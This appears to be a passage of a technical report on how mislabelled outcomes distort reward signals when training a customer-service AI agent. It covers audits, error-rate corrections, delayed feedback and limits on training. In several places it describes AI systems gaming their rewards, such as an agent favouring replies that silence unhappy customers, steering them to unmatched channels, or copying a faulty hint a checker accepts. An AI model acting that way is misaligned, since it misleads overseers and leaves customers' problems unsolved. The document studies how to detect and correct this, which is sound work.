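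For outcome labels, a typical sample is one drawn at random, separately for each behaviour. It must include conversations with no label, since these may be from dissatisfied customers who ignored the survey.

Checking equal numbers of conversations labelled resolved and unresolved can give misleading error rates unless auditors weight the results by how many conversations have each label. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*. Software flags 100 of 1,100 patients as having a disease, and researchers check 50 flagged patients and 50 others. Without weighting, the results suggest that the software finds 94% of people with the disease. It actually finds about 62%, because the 50 unflagged patients represent 1,000, so each missed case among them should count 20 times.

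The same mistake would understate the label errors for behaviour B, whose customers tend to give up silently. If auditors checked 200 conversations with each label, B's false-success rate would appear to be about 0.35 instead of 0.7, and A's about 0.14 instead of 0.3. A company can still sample by label if it weights each group by its real share of conversations. Sampling by label helps when an outcome is rare. For example, if 2% of customers make a formal complaint, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten complaints.

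The auditor then needs evidence from outside the conversation. For a refund, this is the billing record. For a router, it may be a call to the customer a few days later. The auditor has to wait until any promised date has passed and check for later contacts by phone or email, including those from other people on the account. The company can count customers who don't answer as unknown, and calculate how much the results would change if all of them, or none, had their problems solved. The auditor should not see the label or the survey score, because someone who has just read "resolved" may look less hard for signs of failure.

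A second automatic check is cheaper but can also be wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) rewarded a small model for writing programs that passed the three or so tests supplied with each problem. A larger set of about a hundred tests per problem rejected 2,821 of the rewarded programs. Zhang examined all of these under written rules, with people making the final judgements, and could confirm real bugs in only 48%. A company could similarly overstate its label errors if it counted every disagreement between two automatic checks as an error, so it needs to check a language model's judgements before using them to audit labels.

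### How many conversations to audit

Suppose auditors check 400 random conversations for each behaviour. The margin of error for the 15-point gap between A's true resolution rate and B's is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.066

or about 6.6 points, so a typical 95% confidence interval would run from 8 to 22 points. That is enough to show that the labels, which put B nine points ahead, have the order wrong.

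The same audit estimates the error rates, which the company needs if it wants to correct the labels it hasn't audited.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True resolution rate | 70% ± 4.5 points | 55% ± 4.9 points |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.04 |
| False-success rate | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The false-success rates are less certain than the sensitivities, partly because they are estimated only from the unresolved conversations, about 120 for A and 180 for B. Even so, the difference between A's and B's false-success rates is 0.4, with a margin of error of only 0.11.

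When A and B have similar resolution rates, telling them apart takes many more audits. If A resolved 57% of conversations and B 55%, measuring the gap to within one point would take about 19,000 audits of each. At 15 minutes per audit, the 800 audits in the first example take 200 hours, and these 38,000 would take 9,500 hours.

These figures assume that auditors draw each conversation independently. If Zhang's 2,821 answers had been independent, the margin of error would have been about two points, but the actual interval ran from 36% to 61% because the errors clustered in particular problems. An audit of every conversation from one afternoon would have a similar weakness if one faulty product had caused most of those conversations.

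### Auditing the links

The auditor must also check whether each outcome belongs to the conversation it is attached to. The false-link rate for a behaviour is the share of its attached outcomes that belong elsewhere. If only 15% of conversations have a survey, 400 audited conversations will include about 60 with surveys, and an estimated false-link rate of 10% would have a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points. The company would need an extra sample of conversations with surveys. To find missed links, auditors can take surveys and phone calls that the software attached to no chat and look for the chat each one concerns.

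Errors can be concentrated in certain groups even when the overall error rate is low. When Harron and colleagues linked mothers' hospital records to their babies', only 0.9% of the links were false, but twins and other multiple births made up 20% of the false links and 3% of the correct ones. Birthweight was missing from 78% of the babies' records that the software failed to link, compared with 12% of those it linked correctly. A company can compare its own false, missed and correct links in the same way, by topic, channel and behaviour.

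Link errors are easier to estimate when some cases have a known answer. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020) describes a study that linked prisoners to a register of deaths. The software falsely matched a death record to 23 of the 7,558 prisoners known to be still alive. It also matched a death record to 275 (88%) of the 311 known to have died in prison.

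A company could take surveys from customers who only visited its shops and run them through the software that matches surveys to chats. Every match would be a false link. It could also hide the conversation numbers on surveys that customers completed in the chat window, then count how many the software still matched correctly by customer and time. Customers who stay to complete a survey in the window may be easier to match than others, so these rates are only a guide. The company can run the second test, but not the first, separately for A and B.

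Some false links are obvious from the records. Hospital researchers look for records of men admitted for a caesarean section and of patients admitted after their death. The equivalent in customer service is a survey completed before the chat it is linked to began. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the number of false links.

### Measuring again as the agent changes

An audit's error rates apply to the agent that produced the conversations. In the running example, the false-success rate over all conversations rises during training because the agent uses B more. A company that had measured the rate separately for A and B could predict this rise, but not the effect of a change in B itself, such as the agent finding a closing line that silenced more customers.

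Automatic checkers have a related weakness. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that check answers with 15 that write them, and found that the checkers caught fewer wrong answers from stronger writers, whose mistakes were more coherent. Gupta and Joshi report a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but 17% from a strong one. In a training run they describe, where the reward came from the model's own majority vote, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. They recommend measuring error rates on the model's own output at both the start and the end of training.

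Error rates don't always rise during training. In Zhang's experiment, the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat over 400 training steps in two model families and fell in a third. The models already wrote the same faulty programs before training. A company can't tell whether its own error rate has risen, stayed flat or fallen without a second audit.

An audit before training can at least show where undeserved rewards are likely to concentrate. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Problems with more of these programs usually produced more undeserved rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The counts did not predict how much those rewards would harm the model. The harm was small, as the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems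 than one trained with the larger set. A company could likewise audit a few conversations on each topic to find where false successes concentrate, then focus most of its later audits on those topics.

### Cheaper warning signs

A company can also test its labels on a negative control, which is an outcome that the agent could not have influenced. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) says that the thing under study must have no effect on the control outcome, and that the control outcome and the outcome of interest must be open to the same bias.

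Suppose an online shop randomly assigns customers to agent behaviour A or B, and its survey also asks them to rate the courier who delivered their parcel before the chat. Neither behaviour can affect that delivery. If B's customers rate their couriers higher, then B's manner is either making customers give higher ratings in general or discouraging unhappy customers from replying. In both cases, B's own ratings are suspect. The test would not detect errors from counting silence as success.

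Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance how small a difference to treat as zero. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, warns that two opposing biases can cancel out, so that a control shows neither. For example, B might raise the answers of customers who reply while discouraging satisfied customers from replying.

The company can test the labels more directly by using billing records to list customers to whom the agent promised a refund but who had not received it a month later. The share of their conversations labelled resolved is the false-success rate for this kind of failure, and the company can calculate it without reading transcripts. If the rate is much higher under B than under A, the labels probably favour B elsewhere too.

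Comparing confirmed and assumed resolutions is also useful. Per 1,000 conversations, A's 720 recorded successes might consist of 400 confirmed and 320 assumed, and B's 810 of 300 confirmed and 510 assumed. B would then lead by nine percentage points overall but trail by ten in resolutions where the customer said they had been helped. This wouldn't prove a labelling error, because B's customers may be in more of a hurry, but it would give the company a reason to audit B's assumed resolutions first.

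### When the error rates are only ranges

A company that can't afford a full audit may still be able to estimate a range for its label error rates. Quantitative bias analysis calculates how the result would change across that range. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* explains that this requires information from outside the data under study, such as a small audit or the refund test.

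Suppose the company accepts a sensitivity of 0.9 for both behaviours, and believes that the false-success rate is between 0.2 and 0.4 for A and between 0.55 and 0.75 for B. It subtracts each possible false-success rate from the recorded rate and divides by J. A's true resolution rate is then between 64% and 74%, and B's is between 40% and 74%. B could therefore be up to 10 points better than A, or up to 34 points worse.

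The extremes are unlikely to occur together, so researchers often draw the error rates at random from their ranges thousands of times, as *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two rates are independent, A is ahead in 75% of draws.

This result depends on the assumption that the two rates are independent. Both depend on how often the software labels silent customers as resolved, so they may well be high together or low together. If they always rose and fell together, A would be ahead in almost every draw. The company could therefore learn more by finding out why the rates vary than by running more draws.

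### Using audits to correct training

Besides measuring the errors, audits can steer training away from them. Moya and colleagues propose a method called projected audit correction. Let g be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make recorded successes more probable, and h the direction that makes false successes more probable. Ordinary training follows g. Auditors' findings provide an estimate of h, and the method adds

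−λ × [h − (g · h / |g|²) × g]

to each update, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting h alone would make false successes rarer, but could also suppress real ones that resemble them. The second term in the brackets removes the part of h that would change the overall rate of recorded successes. Since each of these is either real or false, whatever the correction takes from the false ones goes to the real ones.

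Auditors can estimate h from a random sample of the recorded successes. If they check a quarter of them, each false one they find counts four times in the estimate. The estimate is right on average as long as every recorded success has some chance of being audited.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on their digit-replacement task, in which the model could copy a faulty hint that the checker accepted. Each run lasted 20 rounds and used 320 answers. The table gives averages over five runs.

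| | Correct answers | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all recorded successes audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, half audited | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Subtracting h alone, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Subtracting h alone, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

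Auditing a quarter of the recorded successes took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Nearly all the improvement came from the audits. The projection sped up learning: after five rounds, 85.0% of answers were correct with it and 65.6% without it. By the end, however, the simpler correction produced slightly more correct answers.

Customer service would be harder than this experiment, where the model had one planted shortcut to unlearn and the audits were instant and always right. A company that audited 800 of a million conversations would have to weight each false success by about a thousand, which would make the estimate of h very noisy. Its auditors would also have to wait days to see whether a refund arrived. By then the agent would have changed, and a correction based on its old conversations might no longer move it in the right direction.

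Other work suggests that occasional accurate feedback may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced a faulty checker with a trusted one at regular intervals. Using the trusted checker at every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but it had to be used at every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the phrase that had triggered the faulty checker's errors.

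The projected correction also assumes that no real success is ever labelled a failure. With a sensitivity of 0.9, one real success in ten goes unrecorded. The correction could then increase the number of recorded real successes while the agent solved fewer problems overall, if the agent lost unrecorded successes faster than it gained recorded ones.

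## Correcting the labels and the reward

Some wrong labels come from the way a company keeps its records, and better record keeping can remove them before training, which leaves less to correct. For the rest, the company can estimate how often the errors occur and adjust the rewards, or pay for better labels.

### Repairing the record

In the example of the returned coat, the shop's records counted both of the AI agent's failures as successes and missed the one conversation in which it helped. If each survey included the number of the contact it covered, Maria's five stars would count toward her own call instead of her husband's. If the shop also matched phone calls to chats and waited more than eight days before finalizing a resolution, her call would cancel the success recorded for her chat. The shop needs both the matching and the longer wait, because the call can correct the chat's label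 only if it is linked to the chat before the label is final.

Her husband's call would still count as a success, because he hung up without noticing the agent's mistake.

A shared conversation number only works if each system passes it to the next. The company can put it in the link to a text-message survey and attach it to a transfer. When the agent tells a customer to phone, it can give her a reference number to enter. Some customers won't enter it, so the company still has to match their calls by phone number or email address. Matching another channel also changes the agent's incentives. If the company matches phone calls but not shop visits, the agent can protect a recorded success by sending customers to a shop, as it could before by telling them to phone.

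Google Cloud can open the customer's record when employees choose which session a late code belongs to, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake. The platform stores the start and end time of each late entry. Engineers could use these times to find codes that employees entered long after a contact and check those first.

### Fresh labels and complete labels

A longer wait catches more returning customers but delays training. If a company updates its agent daily and waits two weeks for each label, it trains on conversations from a version fourteen updates old.

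Online advertisers have the same difficulty, because someone who clicks on an advertisement may make a purchase, called a conversion, much later. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) found that in data from the advertising company Criteo, 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, half came after more than a day, and 13% came after more than two weeks. Advertisers would have to wait at least two weeks to label about 90% of the examples correctly, and the newest examples would have no label.

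Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), the original work on this problem, uses two models. As *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains, one estimates the probability that a click will ever lead to a conversion, and the other estimates how long the conversion takes. If a click has not yet led to a conversion, the two models together give the probability that it still will. After training, engineers keep only the first model.

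In customer service, outcomes that arrive late are usually failures. Suppose that 30% of conversations with behaviour A fail, that every customer with an unsolved problem eventually comes back, and that half of those who have yet to return do so in each three-day period. If a customer has not returned after one day, the probability that the agent solved her problem is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.79) = 0.75. It rises to 0.82 after three days and 0.97 after twelve. The company could use these probabilities as rewards immediately, instead of counting every customer who has not returned as a full success.

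This approach fails for customers who never come back. The model learns how often customers return, and in its data a customer who has given up looks the same as one whose problem is solved. The approach can also fail if the agent's reply changes how long customers take to return. If a customer is waiting for a promised refund, a model based on other customers' return times would count her absence as evidence that her problem was solved.

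Chapelle's method is hard to use in a system that learns continuously. According to *Follow the Prophet* (2021), Ktena and colleagues proposed labelling every example a failure at once and adding a second copy, labelled a success, if a conversion comes later. A customer-service company would do the reverse, labelling every conversation a success at once and adding a copy labelled a failure if the customer returns. If 300 of A's 1,000 customers returned, the data would contain 1,000 successes and 300 failures, so only 23% of the records would be failures. Engineers can correct the model's predictions for the extra copies because the ratio of failures to successes, 300 to 1,000, still gives the true failure rate of 30%.

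*Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) reports that almost all of this work predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and extends it to predict how much customers spend. Predicting the total number of repeat contacts about one problem would need a similar extension, because the total can keep growing after the first repeat contact.

### Working back from the error rates

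If a company knows how often its labels are wrong, it can reverse the formula for the recorded success rate:

true success rate = (recorded success rate − false-success rate) / J

Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced this adjustment because the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it.

In the running example where B's customers give up silently, the false-success rate is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and J is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. An audit that pooled equal numbers of conversations from A and B would find a false-success rate of 0.54 and a J of 0.36.

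| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 72% | 81% |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 70% | 55% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 50% | 75% |

Correcting with separate error rates recovers the true values, but using pooled error rates is worse than making no correction. The pooled correction subtracts 0.54 from both recorded rates, which leaves B's nine-point lead unchanged, and then divides by 0.36, which increases the lead to 25 points. Checking the overall result would not reveal the mistake, because the corrected rates of 50% and 75% average 62.5%, which is the true rate for all the conversations.

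Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula separately to each group and use shared error rates only when the errors are nondifferential. They also point out that unsuitable error rates can give a corrected rate below 0 or above 100%, which an analyst would notice. But a corrected rate can also be wrong and still fall between 0 and 100%. If the company applied A's error rates to B, for example, it would get 85%, which is 30 points too high.

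A corrected estimate can be imprecise even when the error rates used are suitable. Edwards and colleagues estimated what share of pregnant participants in an East African survey had HIV. Of the 225 who took a rapid test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV.

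Dividing by a small J magnifies any uncertainty in the error rates. With 400 audited conversations for each behaviour and millions of labels, A's corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points and B's about 19.

### Correcting individual rewards

Training needs a reward for each conversation as well as a correct average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, correct each one in the same way:

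corrected reward = (recorded reward − false-success rate) / J

Under A, a recorded success then gets a reward of 1.17 and a recorded failure gets −0.5. Under B, the rewards are 1.5 and −3.5. None of these is the correct reward for any single conversation, but the rewards average 0.70 for A and 0.55 for B, as the true outcomes would. The penalty for B's recorded failures is so large because the software misses more than two of B's failures for each one it records.

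Wang, Liu and Li prove that a standard learning method still finds the best policy with these rewards, but the amount of data it may need grows in proportion to 1/J², which is 25 when J is 0.2. In tests on five Atari games, the correction raised one algorithm's average score by over 80% when 10% or 30% of the rewards were wrong.

Engineers can reduce the extra noise by mixing corrected rewards with recorded ones, though this brings back some of the bias. In the running example, an equal mix leaves A three points ahead, but B leads again if recorded rewards make up more than 62.5% of the mix.

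Wang, Liu and Li estimate the error rates by comparing repeated readings of the same reward. This works only if the same action in the same situation always has the same true result, as it may in a video game. Advice to restart a router helps some customers and not others, so if two customers' labels differ, neither label is necessarily wrong.

A company that uses a reward model can correct the model's training instead. The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss for a conversation labelled resolved with

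[(1 − false-success rate) × loss if resolved − (1 − sensitivity) × loss if unresolved] / J

and use a matching formula for the other label. On average, the result equals the loss that accurate labels would give. On an artificial dataset, their methods classified over 88% of examples correctly even when 40% of the labels were wrong.

The proof assumes that an error depends only on the true outcome. Natarajan and colleagues choose the error rates by testing different values on held-out data. If a company's held-out labels contain the same errors as the rest, these tests wouldn't reveal that the software misses more failures under B.

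GRPO can undo such a correction. If engineers subtract the same false-success rate from every reward and divide by the same J, GRPO's own subtraction and division leave the update as it would be without the correction. To change the update, engineers have to use different error rates for different answers in the group, which means deciding which behaviour each answer shows.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds two corrections to GRPO training. The backward correction recovers the true reward on average, like the formula above. The forward correction reweights the updates and needs only the share of right answers that the checker rejects, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking rejected answers. Both corrections improved training on math problems. Models learned faster with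 the forward correction, and their training stayed stable when the checker made more errors.

Knowing only the sensitivity can be enough to correct the reward. If it is 0.9, each recorded success gets a weight of 0.1 and each recorded failure −0.9. Real successes then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and real failures average −J, where J is the sensitivity minus the false-success rate. Training therefore makes failures rarer even if nobody has measured the false-success rate. But this works only if J is the same for every behaviour. In the running example, where J differs, A's conversations average −0.18 and B's −0.09, so training would still favour B.

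Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates and tested it on answer keys whose errors depend on the question. When half the mathematics problems had wrong keys, neither this correction nor any of four other modified algorithms beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on all the benchmarks. All of them remained 3.1–7.3% behind a model trained on correct keys. On database queries with human errors, the correction gave no consistent improvement and made one model significantly worse.

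Zhu and Kang blame the assumptions that errors occur independently of the question and that engineers can estimate how common errors are. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates error rates before correcting the updates, so it also needs usable estimates. Plesner and colleagues warn that overall error rates don't fully describe what a model learns from. In Zhu and Kang's database task, correcting the data worked better than correcting the algorithm. One author proposed each correction and another checked it, and they changed 372 of 600 examples.

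### Weighting doubtful links

If a label may belong to another conversation, training can give it less weight. Bukke and Slawski fit the mixture model, which treats a falsely linked label as a random draw, by repeating two steps. They use the current success rates to estimate the probability that each link is correct, and then recalculate the success rates with each label weighted by that probability. For a label r on one of A's conversations, the weight is

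h × P(r | A) / [h × P(r | A) + (1 − h) × P(r)]

Here h is the probability of a correct link before anyone looks at the label. P(r | A) is the fraction of A's correctly linked conversations that have label r, and P(r) is the fraction of all conversations that do.

Suppose the labels are accurate, but 20% of the links are false, so A's recorded success rate is 68.5% instead of 70%. Starting from 68.5%, the formula weights A's successes by 0.81 and its failures by 0.77. The weighted success rate is 69.7%, and repeating the calculation brings it to 70%. In training, engineers could multiply each conversation's advantage by its weight.

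The two weights are close because a yes-or-no label is weak evidence of whether its link is correct. The calculation works only because it starts with the right value of h. From the labels alone, a company couldn't distinguish a true gap of 15 points with 20% false links from a true gap of 12 points with no false links.

It therefore needs information about the matching process, such as how well two records agreed or which links it can treat as certain. A survey completed in the chat window might have an h close to 1, while a text-message survey that fits three conversations equally well would have an h of about one third.

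Wang, Ben-David and Slawski developed a method that doesn't need this information. It gives each record its own adjustment but penalizes adjustments, so only records that fit the overall pattern badly get a large one. The method works only if the share of false links is small. It is probably better suited to numeric labels than to yes-or-no labels, because neither a success nor a failure is unusual enough to stand out.

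Bukke and Slawski's method assumes that missed links don't bias the sample, and weighting can't recover an outcome that the company never linked to a conversation. The method also doesn't suit conversations transferred to employees, because the labels that result from the employees' work aren't a random sample.

### Having a model read the conversation

A company can also ignore the recorded label and have a language model decide from the conversation whether the agent solved the problem. How well this works depends partly on how much one can learn from customers' own comments, and researchers disagree about that.

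Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that user feedback was a noisy training signal in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Users sometimes praised a chatbot for going along with a harmful request, so rewarding praised answers would encourage it to go along with such requests again. GPT-4o-mini also missed most of the feedback when it labelled entire conversations, finding only 36% of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback. Training on answers rewritten to address users' complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

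Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is valuable but that the usual tests don't show this. They took 1,000 answers that real users had corrected or complained about, and had two models revise each answer with and without the user's comment. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the comment and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed 53% with it and 26% without.

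A separate model then judged the two revisions without being given the comment. When only the feedback-based revision had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A result from Liu and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared answers rewritten to address a complaint with answers the same model wrote from scratch. A reward model preferred the rewritten answers in 48% of comparisons when it was given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't.

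The figures of 34% and 54% are uncertain because a language model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem. On the real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with human ones (kappa 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On artificial examples with planted errors, agreement was much higher (kappa 0.81), but the judge still made many mistakes. It preferred the only corrected answer in 54.6% of cases for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one.

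The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded praise from their experiments and so did not test the kind of feedback that Liu and colleagues found most suspect. For customer service, this is a reason to keep the text of complaints, including those from later contacts, and show it to the judge, but not to trust a customer's thanks, which many confirmed resolutions depend on.

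Silent customers leave no comments. The transcript of Monday's chat doesn't show that restarting the router failed, and the judge needs the billing record to check whether a promised refund was issued.

Relabelling can therefore make the labels more accurate and still leave the comparison wrong. Suppose a judge catches half of the false successes under A, where many customers complain, but only a fifth of those under B, and never rejects a real success. A's recorded success rate falls from 72% to 67.5% and B's from 81% to 74.7%, so B still looks better. The judge would have to catch about 43% of B's false successes to put A ahead.

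A judge may also miss the same errors as the agent. In another of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge chose the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the original error unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the user's comment. Zhu and Kang took their wrong mathematics answers from the model they then trained. With those answers, the model earned 149% more reward on average than with correct ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes. If a judge accepts the agent's habitual mistakes, training could reinforce them in the same way.

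Zhu and Kang's procedure for checking their judge would also work for a company. They read 100 of the judge's decisions, added the kinds of mistakes they found to its instructions, and tested it again on a new sample. They found no errors in the final 100 decisions, which suggests a true error rate below about 3%. A company would need a separate sample for each behaviour, and evidence from outside the transcript to judge it.

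### Combining audits with cheap labels

If the audited conversations are a random sample of those the company wants to measure, it can use them more efficiently than by reversing the error rates. It can calculate how often each label turns out to mean a real success. Under B, 61.1% of conversations labelled resolved are real successes, and so are 28.9% of those labelled unresolved. The company then applies these shares to all its labels:

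0.81 × 0.611 + 0.19 × 0.289 = 0.55

With 400 audits of each behaviour and millions of labels, the margins of error in percentage points are:

| Method | A | B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 4.5 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Audits combined with labels in this way | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Reversing the audited error rates | 5.8 | 18.6 | 19.5 |

The labels help most where they are most accurate. For A, they help as much as 60% more audits would, but for B only as much as about 7% more. Reversing the error rates does worse than ignoring the labels, so it makes sense mainly when the error rates come from another source, such as an earlier audit.

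The shares can also serve as rewards. A conversation labelled resolved would earn 0.875 under A and 0.611 under B, and one labelled unresolved would earn 0.25 under A and 0.289 under B. The average rewards are again 0.70 for A and 0.55 for B. These rewards vary far less than rewards of 1.5 and −3.5 because they all stay between 0 and 1.

But the shares become outdated when a behaviour improves. If B began to resolve 75% of conversations with the same error rates, its recorded success rate would rise from 81% to 85%. The old shares would put its true rate at 56%, while reversing the error rates would correctly give 75%. Reversing the error rates fails when customers start giving up silently more often, which changes the false-success rate.

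### Limiting how far training may go

Label error rates can drift during training, as Rad and colleagues also note, so a correction made beforehand can gradually stop working. A company can limit the damage by pausing training once the recorded success rate has risen by a set amount and auditing the labels again before continuing.

Suppose the company trains on uncorrected labels, starting from an even mix of A and B, with a limit that stops training once the measured resolution rate has risen two points, from 76.5% to 78.5%. By then the agent uses B in 72% of conversations, and its true resolution rate has fallen from 62.5% to 59.2%. Without the limit, the true rate would fall to 55%. The limit would also pause training when the agent was really improving, until an audit showed that training could continue.

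An 80% chance of detecting a 3.3-point drop as statistically significant would take about 3,400 audits of each version. Comparing the behaviours that training has made more common with those it has made rarer takes fewer audits. A and B differ by 15 points, which 400 audits of each can usually detect. But engineers have to work out what has changed in the agent's conversations, and they may miss a change they weren't looking for.

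The company should also keep a copy of the agent from before training. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a behaviour that has almost disappeared recovers very slowly, even with perfect rewards. When B's share is 99%, the factor [b(1 − b)]² is about 640 times smaller than at an even mix. Restarting from the saved copy with corrected rewards would therefore be much faster than bringing A back in the current version.
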